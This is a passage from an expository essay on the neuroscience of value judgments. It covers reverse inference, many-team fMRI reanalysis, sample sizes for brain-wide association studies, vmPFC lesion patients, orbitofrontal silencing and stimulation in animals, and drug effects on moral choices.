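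His account still depends on innate reward to make approval matter, and Byrnes could accept that culture decides what earns approval. They disagree about how far the innate part determines the result. Researchers could compare people who grew up with similar talk about honesty but differ in how strongly they react to approval, and people who react similarly but grew up with different ideas about whom it is acceptable to deceive. If reactions to approval predicted honesty in anonymous games better than upbringing did, innate drives would explain more of that honesty. If upbringing predicted it better, the systems that people share with rats would explain little about why the trustee kept her promise to a stranger.

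## How much can be inferred from the published correlations?

Most of the brain imaging evidence in these disputes is correlational. Some correlations relate brain activity to what a person is judging at that moment, and others relate differences between people's brains to differences in their traits or values. What can be inferred from any of them depends on which mental process the activity reflects, whether another analyst would have found the same correlation in the same data, and whether it would replicate in other people.

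### From an active region to a mental process

Baumgartner and colleagues interpreted the brain activity of future cheats as a sign of emotional conflict. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, because it runs from the activity of a region back to a mental process. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack analysed it using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence:

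P(valuation | activity) = P(activity | valuation) × P(valuation) / P(activity).

Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve valuation and in 30% of tasks that don't. Before looking at the scans, a researcher thinks a new task is as likely to involve valuation as not. Out of 200 such tasks, 100 involve valuation, and 60 of these activate the region. Of the other 100, 30 activate it. The region is therefore active in 90 tasks, of which 60 involve valuation, so seeing activity raises the probability of valuation from one half to two thirds. A researcher who started at 20% should end up at one third.

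The inference depends mostly on how rarely the region is active when people aren't valuing anything, and only a little on how reliably it responds when they are. If the region were active in 95% of valuation tasks, seeing it active would raise the probability that someone is valuing something from 50% to 76%. If it were still active in only 60% of valuation tasks but in just 5% of other tasks, the probability would rise to 92%.

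The meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues doesn't supply the rate of activity in tasks without valuation, because all of its studies involved valuation. That rate may not be low, since attention and arousal often accompany value. Activity in a second region can strengthen the inference. If that region had the same percentages as the first and responded independently, activity in both would raise the probability to 80%. But the vmPFC and the ventral striatum often respond to the same events, so activity in both probably raises it by less.

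Many studies of value don't use reverse inference. Researchers start with an estimated value and look for brain activity that follows it. Reverse inference happens when someone uses their results to interpret activity in a different experiment. For example, vmPFC activity rose with students' approval of violent protests. Concluding from earlier studies of value that the students' brains were assigning value to the violence would be a reverse inference.

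The percentages also depend on the statistical threshold a region's signal must pass to count as "active", and fainter signals pass it in larger samples. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, think an exactly zero response is unlikely anywhere in the brain's grey matter. If so, with enough data every region would count as active in every task, and only the strength of the activity would help to identify the process.

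### Seventy analyses of one experiment

Poldrack also helped organise the best test of how much such choices matter. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave the same fMRI data to 70 teams and asked each to test the same nine hypotheses. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research. They were asked to analyse the data as they normally would and answer yes or no to each hypothesis within 100 days.

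The data came from 108 people who accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum of money or losing another. For half of them, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains. For the other half, gains and losses covered the same range. The hypotheses concerned whether the brain puts gains and losses on one scale, which matters for the common currency. If it does, activity in value regions should rise with the possible gain and fall with the possible loss. Alternatively, losses might raise activity in regions associated with negative emotion, such as the amygdala.

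| Hypothesis | Teams answering yes, smaller losses | Teams answering yes, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | 37.1% | 21.4% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| vmPFC activity falls with the possible loss | 84.3% | 32.9% |
| Amygdala activity rises with the possible loss | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The ninth hypothesis, that the amygdala responds more strongly to losses in the group with equal ranges, also got a yes from 5.7% of teams. On average across the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is half.

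No two teams analysed the data in the same way. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, had already analysed one experiment with 6,912 combinations of common analysis steps and found that some outcomes were fairly consistent across them while others were not. But he generated the combinations himself, and nobody knew how much the choices of real laboratories would differ. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that teams with spatially smoother maps, in which neighbouring points have more similar values, were more likely to answer yes. At least four teams answered yes for every hypothesis, including the three about the amygdala. A laboratory that expected any of these results could therefore have published it without doing anything unusual.

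Researchers in the field expected far more teams to say yes than the 28% who did on average. In a betting market with real payouts, those who had not analysed the data predicted an average of 69%, and those who had analysed it predicted 60%.

The teams agreed more than their answers suggest. An fMRI analysis first produces a map with a statistic for each of more than 100,000 small cubes of brain, called voxels, and then applies a threshold. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues compared the maps from before the threshold and found that, for each hypothesis, a large cluster of teams had similar maps, with average correlations between 0.44 and 0.85. In one group of participants, seven teams had maps of the response to gains that ran opposite to the other teams' maps. At least four of the seven had mistakenly not separated the effect of a larger gain properly from the effect of doing the task at all.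 Doing the task tends to lower activity in value regions.

Taylor and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the threshold. They looked at nine teams' maps for one hypothesis, and most showed similar patterns that differed mainly in strength. A cut-off can turn a small difference in strength into a yes and a no, just as temperatures of 37.9 and 38.1 degrees fall on either side of a 38-degree cut-off for fever. They think people who cite the experiment only as proof that fMRI is unreliable overlook how similar the maps were.

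That seems right about the overall patterns, but less so about the value regions. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one lenient threshold and the same anatomical borders to every map, the teams' results still differed. In the two groups, 73% and 39% of the maps showed activity in the vmPFC in response to gains, and 16% and 23% showed it in the ventral striatum. The striatal region contained only 173 voxels, so two maps could be very similar over the whole brain and still differ there.

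Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also combined all the maps statistically. The combined maps supported a fall in vmPFC activity with larger losses in both groups. They supported a rise in vmPFC and ventral striatum activity with larger gains only in the group with equal ranges, even though fewer teams had reported a vmPFC response to gains in that group (21%) than in the other (37%). The seven reversed maps came from the other group and may have pulled its combined result down. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a methods paper that reuses 55 teams' maps, notes that analyses of this kind assume every team's method is correct, which was not the case here.

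These results are a reason for caution about studies that find no effect. Most teams didn't report that the ventral striatum responded to gains, even though each group had 54 people, the goods were sums of money, and the region is one of the two with the best evidence for a general value signal. With less than half as many participants, Ugazio and colleagues could easily have missed an area that tracks the value of both lives and money. Agreement between the 70 teams would not settle such questions either, because it would show only that analysts can get the same result from the same participants' data.

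### Why small samples exaggerate differences between people

The gambling experiment tests whether the vmPFC is more active for a larger gain than for a smaller one within the same person. Other studies test whether people who differ in some lasting trait also differ in their brains. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) called these brain-wide association studies and found that small samples badly distort their results.

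Suppose the true correlation between how much people value security and the size of some brain region is 0.06. A researcher scans 25 people, which is about the median for neuroimaging. By chance, the correlation in a sample of that size will typically be off by about 0.2 in either direction. It will be statistically significant only if it is above 0.40 or below −0.40. Any significant result therefore overestimates the size of the correlation more than sixfold, and about one in five such results will have the wrong sign. Researchers and journals prefer to publish significant results, so readers see the overestimates. A stricter threshold makes the overestimation worse in small samples, because only the most exaggerated correlations pass it.

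Marek and colleagues used three datasets, with about 50,000 people in total, to estimate how large the true correlations are. Their main analysis covered 3,928 children aged 9 and 10 whose scans met strict standards. They correlated the thickness of the cortex and the connections between brain regions at rest with 41 measures of demographics, cognition and mental health. The median correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.01. Only the top 1% of about 11 million correlations exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second sample was 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation between people. Adjusting for circumstances such as parental income reduced the strongest correlations further.

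A standard approximation gives the number of people a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual threshold:

*n* ≈ (2.8 / *r*)².

Detecting a correlation of 0.06 requires about 2,200 people, a figure that Marek and colleagues also give. A researcher who searches the whole brain needs about 9,500, because avoiding false alarms requires a stricter threshold. About 5% of the associations replicated in a second sample of the same size when samples had fewer than 500 people, compared with 25% when each sample had nearly 2,000.

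Marek and colleagues did not measure held values, so correlations between values and brain measures could be larger than those they reported. But they found stronger associations for cognitive tests than for mental health questionnaires, and researchers usually measure held values with questionnaires.

A real relationship can also go undetected in a small sample. Ugazio and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's sensitivity to delay and their sensitivity to a patient's deservingness, but with 25 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.35. The two traits could be moderately related in either direction, so this result is weak evidence about whether people use separate systems for moral and financial choices.

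### What smaller studies can still show

Marek and colleagues defend small imaging studies that compare a person with herself, as well as those in which the researcher produces the effect with a task or a treatment, and studies of brain damage. When each participant makes a hundred choices, many differences between people, such as brain size and blood flow, cancel out, and averaging over trials reduces the noise. Most evidence for value signals during choice comes from experiments of this kind. Testing the claim that liberals and conservatives respond differently to moral violations means comparing people with one another, which requires a much larger sample.

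The harder dispute concerns models that combine many brain measures to predict a trait. Such a model can easily fit chance patterns in its sample. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, showed this by shuffling people's scores to remove any real relationship with the brain measures. Models tested on the same people they were built from still predicted the shuffled scores with a correlation of about 0.5. Marek and colleagues had measured accuracy in their first sample this way, so a large drop in the second sample was to be expected.

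The standard remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers build the model on some participants and test it on the rest. Using this method, Spisak and colleagues found that samples of 75 to 500 were enough for five of six characteristics, or three if they used Marek and colleagues' algorithm. One of the five was age, which they included as a reference. The data came from young adults and a single scanner, and they warn against generalising too far.

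The two groups agree on how many participants are needed to replicate an effect of a given size. Spisak and colleagues calculate that a replication needs 801 participants if the model explains 1% of the variation between people and 399 if it explains 2%, close to what the formula above gives. The groups disagree about how large an effect researchers can obtain with good measures and good models. Nobody will know how large it is for held values until someone builds such a model and tests it on new people.

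Prediction works best for a person's momentary state. Spisak and colleagues point to a model of physical pain trained on as few as 20 people that worked in more than 600 others from 20 independent studies. How much someone wants the snack in front of her is also a momentary state, so a model of it might do comparably well. How much she values honesty throughout her life is a trait, which is harder to predict. Models that combine many measures are also harder to interpret than a single correlation, so even an accurate model might not identify the process behind the judgment.

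### Held values, ideology and brain structure

In *Nonlinear Associations between Human Values and Neuroanatomy*, Zacharopoulos, Hanel and colleagues studied such lasting values directly. They asked 85 students in Cardiff to rate how important 56 items, such as equality, pleasure and obedience, were as guiding principles in their lives. They used the ratings to score each student on Schwartz's ten types of value, then compared the scores with the structure of the students' brains.

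They were less interested in single correlations than in their pattern. If the ten values form a circle, then a brain measure that correlates positively with power should correlate less strongly with power's neighbours and negatively with the values opposite. Plotted in order round the circle, the ten correlations should follow a wave:

*ŷ* = *a* + *b* sin(*cx* + *d*),

where *x* is the position of the value on the circle and *ŷ* is the predicted correlation. The measure of fit is the variation the wave leaves unexplained, divided by the total variation between the ten correlations. Zero is a perfect fit, and they counted anything below 0.20 as good. The total volume of white matter, the tissue that connects brain regions, scored 0.07. The proportion of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, scored 0.12. Total grey matter volume scored 0.61 and so did not fit.

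None of the ten correlations with white matter volume was statistically significant on its own, though ten weak correlations could still form a real wave. But the fit measures only the wave's shape, so it would be equally good if every correlation were a tenth as large and white matter volume were almost unrelated to values.

Chance could also produce a wave more easily than Zacharopoulos and colleagues assume. They estimated that a score below 0.20 would arise by accident about once in 200 tests, using simulations in which the ten correlations varied independently. Real correlations don't vary independently, because people who care a lot about benevolence also tend to care about universalism, and less about power. If the students with the most white matter happened to care little for benevolence, they would probably also care less for universalism and more for power, and their ratings alone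 would make the correlations look something like a wave.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues reply that total skull volume correlated more strongly with several values, yet fitted the wave less well. This shows that the ratings don't guarantee a wave, but it doesn't show how often they would produce one by chance. A better test would shuffle the brain measures among the students, keep each student's ratings together, and count how often a wave appears.

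Their more specific findings are weaker still. People who cared more about conformity, security and tradition had less white matter at one spot towards the back of the brain, but the effect was significant in a single voxel. The researchers could not correct for the number of values and regions they had tested, and they asked for independent studies. If the true correlation between a value and a region is 0.06, a study of 85 people has less than a one in ten chance of detecting it. The researchers also point out that a correlation would not reveal the cause. For example, physical activity is associated with more myelin, and people with different values may differ in how active they are.

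Political ideology raises similar problems. According to Zacharopoulos and colleagues, Kanai, Feilden, Firth and Rees reported in 2011 that more liberal people had more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, and that more conservative people had a larger right amygdala. Because this finding compares different people, estimating the strength of the relationship requires a large sample. Even a precise estimate would reveal little about particular values, because each ideology draws on several values and the combination varies between countries. Nor does a larger amygdala show that conservatives are more fearful. That would be a reverse inference from the region's size, without even a measure of its activity, and it would rely on calling the amygdala the "fear centre", a name LeDoux rejects.

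### Choosing which results to check

In 2017, before most of this work appeared, Sarma and colleagues proposed a systematic effort to replicate the research that an understanding of human values depends on. They modelled it on the Center for Open Science's large projects to repeat key experiments in psychology and cancer biology. Because not every study can be repeated, they suggested starting with "linchpin results", those that would strengthen confidence in a whole body of work if they held up. Anyone could nominate studies on a wiki-style site, and experts would debate the nominations, perhaps in structured rounds, until they agreed on what to test.

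The first candidates they named were the findings behind theories of emotion, especially those that bear on whether emotions are innate, as Panksepp held, or constructed, as Barrett holds. This choice suits their proposal, because its mammalian layer of values depends on Panksepp's findings. They also mentioned experienced meditators' claims to special insight into emotion, and theories that infants develop a sense of self by learning to predict their caregivers. They left open who would coordinate the work and which studies to repeat.

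The later evidence suggests some changes to the plan. Repeating a small comparison between people at its original size would be nearly useless, because it would usually fail even if the effect were real. Repeating an imaging experiment leaves open whether the result depends on one laboratory's methods, so several teams should analyse the new data. Replication can't settle disputes about definitions, such as what counts as an emotion. Sarma and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and proposed workshops and special journal issues for important controversies that experiments alone would not resolve.

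The table sorts some of the main findings by how well independent work supports them. "Untested" means that at most one study supports the finding.

| Finding | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum rises with the value of an outcome to a person | Replicated | Many studies agree on the location, though single studies often miss it |
| Young rats still play without a cortex | Replicated | Panksepp's group confirmed it, although their rats pinned each other less |
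| Amygdala activity rises with possible losses | Contested | Few of the 70 teams found it, but other researchers report that amygdala damage removes the aversion to losing money |
| The brain values lives and money in separate currencies | Contested | Imaging studies point in different directions |
| Distinct emotions come from inherited systems | Contested | Researchers disagree about what counts as an emotion |
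| A person's brain responds equally to two different goods that are worth the same to her | Untested | Imaging has mostly shown that the responses overlap in location |
| The importance of a value and the liking of an object have different bases in the brain | Untested | As of 2013 it had no replication, and the experiment changed the questions and the items together |
| White matter varies with values in a wave | Untested | The evidence comes from 85 students |

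Some of these would be easy to check. The shuffling test for the wave needs only the data that Zacharopoulos and colleagues already have. The difference between importance and liking appears within each person, so a moderate sample might be enough. But a reliable estimate of how brain structure varies with people's values would probably take thousands of scans.

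## What happens to value judgments when the brain is damaged or stimulated?

Scanning thousands of people would make a correlation between brain activity and a value judgment more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether the activity helps to produce the judgment. Researchers investigate that by studying people and animals whose brains have been damaged or stimulated. Most of the human evidence comes from patients with damage to the vmPFC.

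### Gage and EVR

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, thought his character had changed. Harlow, quoted in *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), described Gage as having become irreverent and profane, with little deference for his companions. Gage also misjudged money, and "would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles" that he had picked up in an old river bed.

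The record on Gage is thin. Harlow published his fullest account twenty years after the accident, when Gage was dead. Nobody had given Gage formal tests or examined his brain after his death, so later researchers had to estimate the damage from his skull. Without more detail, it is hard to tell from the remark about the pebbles whether Gage prized them or had lost his sense of what a thousand dollars would buy. He drove a stagecoach in Chile for several years, which suggests that he recovered better than the famous descriptions imply.

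The patient known as EVR is much better documented. The neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985, after surgeons had removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His basic intellectual abilities seemed intact, but choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared seating plans, menus and management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. Despite warnings from family and friends, he also put all his savings into a business with a former colleague whom their company had fired, and he went bankrupt.

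Even a good description of one patient doesn't show what caused his behaviour. People with healthy brains also trust bad business partners, and EVR's trouble choosing restaurants could come from an inability to value them, to compare them, or to stop gathering information. Doctors also tend to write about the most striking patients. Messimeris and colleagues therefore reviewed only studies that compared groups of patients on controlled tasks.

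### Pleasure without its signal

These studies have been sorted by the stage of a decision, starting with the moment a person receives a reward. Activity in the vmPFC rises with how pleasant people find money, food or music. If this activity produced the pleasure, damage to the vmPFC should reduce that pleasure.

The evidence that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) reduces pleasure is weak. In one study, patients with vmPFC damage reported less happiness than patients with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex. But in a larger group of combat veterans with penetrating head wounds, those with vmPFC damage on both sides showed no greater loss of pleasure in questionnaires or clinical interviews. In a gambling task, patients rated their winnings as pleasant, and their bodies responded normally to the money. They did feel less disappointment than other people and no regret,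 but later studies attributed this to damage farther to the side, in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex.

Messimeris and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC codes pleasure without causing it. A car's fuel gauge similarly tracks the petrol level, but removing it doesn't empty the tank. The driver notices the loss only when deciding whether to stop for petrol. A signal in the vmPFC could likewise record how pleasant a reward was, for use in later decisions.

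About half of the relevant studies in Bartra and colleagues' meta-analysis found more vmPFC activity when people received something more valuable. Despite this correlation, the lesion studies are evidence that the vmPFC isn't necessary for pleasure. It might still contribute to pleasure in healthy people, with other areas, such as the ventral striatum, taking over after an injury.

### Learning that a good thing has turned bad

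Damage has clearer effects on learning. The best-known test is the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Over ten cards, a person might win $1,000 and lose $1,250 with a bad deck, or win $500 and lose $250 with a good one. Patients with vmPFC damage tend to keep drawing from the bad decks.

This was once the main evidence that such patients can't anticipate the consequences of their choices. But patients with other kinds of damage also do badly, and the task tests several abilities at once. The bad decks look better at first because their gains are larger, so a player has to form a preference and then reverse it. When researchers test these abilities separately, patients have the most trouble with the reversal. They learn about as well as other people which pictures reliably bring a reward. Results vary between studies when the pictures bring a reward only some of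 the time. But when a picture stops bringing rewards, most studies find that patients are slow to change their choices.

Patients with vmPFC damage also have trouble adjusting their choices when their own state changes. In one experiment, people ate a particular food until they no longer wanted it. Healthy people then avoided the pictures that led to that food, while the patients went on choosing them.

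Experiments on monkeys further divide this ability into updating a value and using it to choose. According to *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, monkeys need the amygdala to update the value of a food they have eaten their fill of. After the update, they can choose correctly without the amygdala. They also need the OFC, and the two areas have to interact. An imaging study that found activity in both areas during such a choice could not have shown that the amygdala is needed for the update but not for the choice.

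### Variable choices and circular choices

The next stage is choosing between options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cited evidence that patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) make circular choices more often than other people. This seemed to support the theory that the OFC holds the values that keep choices consistent, but later work suggests a more modest explanation.

Suppose someone values three snacks at 3, 2 and 1, and chooses between any two of them according to

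P(better snack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in value and β, as before, is how consistently she acts on it. With a β of 2, she picks the better of two neighbouring snacks 88% of the time, and the best over the worst 98% of the time. If she makes each of the three choices once, they will form a circle about 3% of the time. With a β of 0.5, these percentages fall to 62% and 73%, and a circle appears about 21% of the time. Her values are the same in both cases, and only the noise has increased.

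To distinguish noise from truly circular preferences, researchers have to repeat each choice many times and look at what the person usually picks. Messimeris and colleagues describe a study that did this, in which patients with vmPFC damage chose more variably but had fundamentally transitive preferences. The effects are small, and one study found none. Since patients still choose readily, the vmPFC may keep valuations steady from one occasion to the next, while other areas, including the ventral striatum, can support a choice without it.

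Noise might also explain some disagreements between studies of patience and risk. Some studies report that patients are more impatient for money than other people, and others find no difference. Deficits in effort are moderate. When rewards were larger, patients moved their eyes less vigorously than healthy people did, but damage to the ventral striatum and the neighbouring pallidum eliminated the effect of reward on effort.

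Another possibility is that the vmPFC matters only for certain comparisons. Patients with vmPFC damage weighed the features of artworks differently from other people, but not the features of houses. A buyer can roughly add up a house's merits, whereas the effect of a colour in a painting depends on what surrounds it. Some recent work suggests that patients have trouble specifically when an option's worth depends on how its features combine.

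### How patients treat other people

People with vmPFC damage also behave differently towards others. They give less money to anonymous strangers, even those who are suffering. They are less reluctant than most to have contact with people described as socially deviant. They trust unfamiliar people less and are slow to revise their opinion of someone after learning how that person behaves.

In one game in the review, which resembles the one in Bern but without the promise, trustees with vmPFC damage returned less than healthy trustees did. In another study, however, patients were more likely than others to contribute to a common pot, even though each would have earned more by keeping the money, so the damage doesn't simply make people selfish.

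The ultimatum game gave even less consistent results. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. In early studies, patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people, although their reported anger was normal. In a later study, they did so only when the experimenter described the money as an amount they would receive later, not when the cash lay in front of them. A more recent study found that patients accepted unfair offers more often than other people did.

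These contradictions are not surprising, because studies typically include about ten patients or fewer, and the patients differ from one another. Some had strokes, others had tumours that grew slowly enough for the brain to adapt, and many have damage on only one side. If either side can function well enough alone, one-sided damage will show no effect. Few studies include patients with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and without that comparison researchers can't tell whether a deficit is specific to the vmPFC.

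### More willing to sacrifice one person

The most influential study of moral judgment after brain damage is by Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*. They gave moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley cases, to six patients with damage to the vmPFC on both sides, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The groups gave similar answers to non-moral problems, to impersonal dilemmas, and to personal dilemmas in which hardly anyone would approve of the harm. But the patients with vmPFC damage were more likely than the other groups to approve of the harm in personal dilemmas that divide people, such as the case of the crying baby.

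This seemed to strongly support Greene's dual-process theory, because the damage might have removed the emotional reaction and left only the calculation of lives saved. In a later study that Messimeris and colleagues cite, patients also lacked the change in skin conductance (a sign of bodily arousal) that other people show before approving of such acts.

Other findings make this interpretation less convincing. Later studies found that patients also gave more utilitarian answers to impersonal dilemmas, so the effect doesn't depend on the feature the original theory emphasised. The early ultimatum game results fit the interpretation badly too, because someone who merely calculates should accept any offer above zero. When patients judged someone's conduct, they relied more on the outcome and less on the intention than other people did. They seem to have trouble combining the two into one verdict,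 which is a different problem from lacking a gut reaction to harm.

A person can also approve of a sacrifice without caring more about those it saves. In the invented example of the trolley problem, saving five people at the cost of one had a value of 4, and the stored value of pushing someone was −8.75. If an injury weakened that aversion to −3, the total would be 1 and she would push, even though she cared no more about the five than before. The patients' lower generosity makes this kind of explanation more plausible than the idea that they had come to care more about the general good.

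But on Cushman's account, the aversion to pushing is the stored value of an *action*. According to the studies in the review, people need the vmPFC to learn the values of things they see, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up, to learn the values of actions. The patients presumably learned their aversion to pushing people before their injury, and remembering a value may need different brain areas from learning it. Still, the lesion evidence doesn't clearly identify the vmPFC as the source of the aversion.

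### Switching the orbitofrontal cortex off

In animals, researchers can silence a chosen brain area for a few seconds and compare the same animal's choices with and without the silencing. They usually use optogenetics, in which a virus makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and laser light delivered through an optical fibre switches those neurons off.

In Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, six rats chose between different numbers of flavoured pellets, such as bacon and banana. On average, the rats valued one pellet of their preferred flavour as much as 1.65 of the other. Silencing the medial orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) changed this ratio by 0.3%, and the experiment could have detected a change of about 10%. The rats' choices were no noisier than before, and they remained transitive. The same laboratory had already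 found that silencing the lateral OFC had no effect in this task.

A negative result is informative only if the silencing worked. One reviewer of the 2018 paper worried that the protein might not have had time to build up before the choice test. Gardner and colleagues replied that testing had begun seven to eight weeks after the injections and had shown no effect at any point in the following eight weeks. In the same rats, silencing the area reduced how long they would keep working for pellets that required more and more lever presses. The reduction was fairly small, but it is good evidence that the laser had some effect.

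Kuwabara and colleagues found the opposite in mice. When they silenced the lateral OFC of seven mice choosing between water and sugar water, the rate at which the mice traded one for the other changed erratically from session to session, and their choices became noisier. Kuwabara and colleagues attributed the rat laboratory's earlier failure with the lateral OFC partly to weaker silencing. The virus works less reliably in rats, and the rats had made their choices before doing the task meant to confirm the silencing, so the protein had had less time to build up.

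A difference between species can't be the whole explanation, because silencing the OFC also disrupted rats' choices in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023). The rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon drinks. Silencing the OFC made them less likely to choose the larger drink and disrupted their individual flavour preferences. Silencing part of the striatum also made them worse at choosing the larger drink but left their flavour preferences intact. The prelimbic cortex and the mediodorsal thalamus, which earlier studies had linked to such decisions, did not matter for this task.

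Gore and colleagues then silenced only the fibres that run from the OFC to that part of the striatum. The rats again had trouble choosing the larger drink but kept their flavour preferences. When only one drink was on offer, they still responded faster for larger amounts, so they could see the signals and remember what they meant. Recordings also supported an influence from the OFC to the striatum. When a rat chose the larger drink, OFC activity reflected the coming choice about 24 milliseconds before striatal activity did. When it chose the smaller one, striatal activity tended to reflect the choice first. Silencing the fibres showed that this pathway affects the choice, whereas the earlier recordings in monkeys had mainly found neurons whose activity matched it.

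### Pushing values up with a current

Experimenters can also increase brain activity. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) summarises experiments in which monkeys chose between two juices while an electric current stimulated their orbitofrontal cortex. Currents of up to about 50 microamperes biased the monkeys towards whichever juice had the larger range of values in that session.

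Range adaptation predicts this odd result. The neuron in the earlier example can fire up to 20 times a second. Suppose the current adds two impulses a second. If offers of a juice go up to four drops, each drop adds five impulses a second, so the current has the same effect as an extra 0.4 of a drop. If offers go up to ten drops, each drop adds only two impulses a second, so the current has the same effect as a whole extra drop. If the two juices are equally good, a current that affects both kinds of neuron should therefore favour the juice offered in amounts of up to ten drops. We wouldn't expect this if the current only distracted or excited the monkey, so the result is some of the best evidence that value signals in the OFC influence choices.

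In the 2022 experiment, two monkeys saw one offer after the other while the researchers applied a much weaker current of 5 to 15 microamperes. The current had almost no effect during the first offer. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, made choices less consistent but did not change the relative value of the juices. The monkeys did not make more errors or respond more slowly, so loss of interest probably does not explain the effect. Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the OFC helps compare values as well as represent them.

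That conclusion needs an independent replication. Choices became noisier at 5 to 15 microamperes and again at 125, but not at 25 or 50. Ballesta and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, while the strongest also disturb fibres passing nearby.

A press release about the earlier stimulation experiments, WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, went further and called values in the OFC "a necessary part of making a choice". Stimulation can show that an area influences choices, but not that the brain needs the area to make them. To show that, researchers have to remove the area's contribution, as the rodent experiments tried to do. In the same release, Padoa-Schioppa suggested that the circuit is probably also involved in choosing a career or a spouse, but experiments with juice can't show this.

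### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict probably comes from how familiar the choices were. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, changed the value of one of the foods before the test. Silencing the OFC now disrupted the rats' choices, which is consistent with the patients who kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it.

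Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, tested rats on two kinds of new choice. In the first, rats that knew a pair of foods chose between new amounts of them, such as three pellets against six. They followed their established preferences at once, even with the OFC silenced, so they had not just memorised a response to each display. In the second, rats chose between two familiar foods that they had never had to compare. Even healthy rats were unsure at first, and silencing the lateral OFC made them more unsure.

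The healthy rats' uncertainty matters for the common currency hypothesis because a rat that had already stored the values of bacon and grape on one scale should have known which it preferred the first time it had to choose. The rats apparently had to work out part of the preference when they met the new pair. Once they had, they could choose without the OFC.

Familiarity doesn't explain everything, since the mice and rats in the other laboratories were also well practised. The studies also differed in how they silenced the OFC and which part they silenced. Silencing an area can also make an animal solve the task in another way. Kuwabara's mice fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice, whereas the weak current in monkeys made choices noisier without increasing such habits. If a task has an easy alternative solution, silencing an area may have little effect on performance even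 if the animal normally relies on that area.

### Changing judgments for an hour

The magnetic pulses and weak currents used to stimulate the brains of healthy people mainly reach the surface. The vmPFC lies too deep, so most stimulation studies of moral judgment target other areas.

Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) aimed magnetic pulses at the right temporoparietal junction, which imaging had linked with thinking about other people's beliefs. In one kind of story, a woman puts a powder in a friend's coffee, believing that it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Participants judged such failed attempts at harm more permissible after these pulses than after pulses to a nearby control site. Their ratings shifted along a scale, but they still did not think attempted murder was acceptable. The samples were also small. But the pulses directly changed activity in a region that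 imaging had only correlated with such judgments, and the judgments changed as the region's supposed function predicts.

Patients with vmPFC damage also give less weight to intentions. The similar effects of disrupting the two areas fit the account by Decety and colleagues, in which the temporoparietal junction supplies the vmPFC with information about intentions. Researchers could test this by applying the pulses to patients with vmPFC damage. If the two areas belong to one pathway, the pulses should affect these patients less than they affect healthy people.

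Drugs act on the whole brain, so their effects are little help in identifying which regions are involved, but they can change how strongly people react to harm. Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels. Compared with a placebo, it made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, particularly in the more emotional dilemmas. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Early studies had found that vmPFC damage had the opposite effect on both measures.

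In 2015, Crockett and a different group of colleagues followed this up with a study in which choices had real consequences. Participants chose between sums of money and painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. After citalopram, they gave up nearly twice as much money to prevent a shock to either person. This supports the earlier finding with a different task, though the same researcher led both studies. Because people also paid more to spare themselves, the result suggests that the drug made harm in general more aversive and did not affect a specifically moral process.

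Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat a disorder, can change preferences for longer. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who was treated with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Some months after treatment began, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music and listened to almost nothing else. The passion disappeared when the batteries ran down and returned when the stimulation resumed. The repeated change makes coincidence unlikely, but this case involves only one patient and his taste in music. Nobody has shown that such stimulation can make a person think a particular act is right.

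### Knowing what is right and not caring

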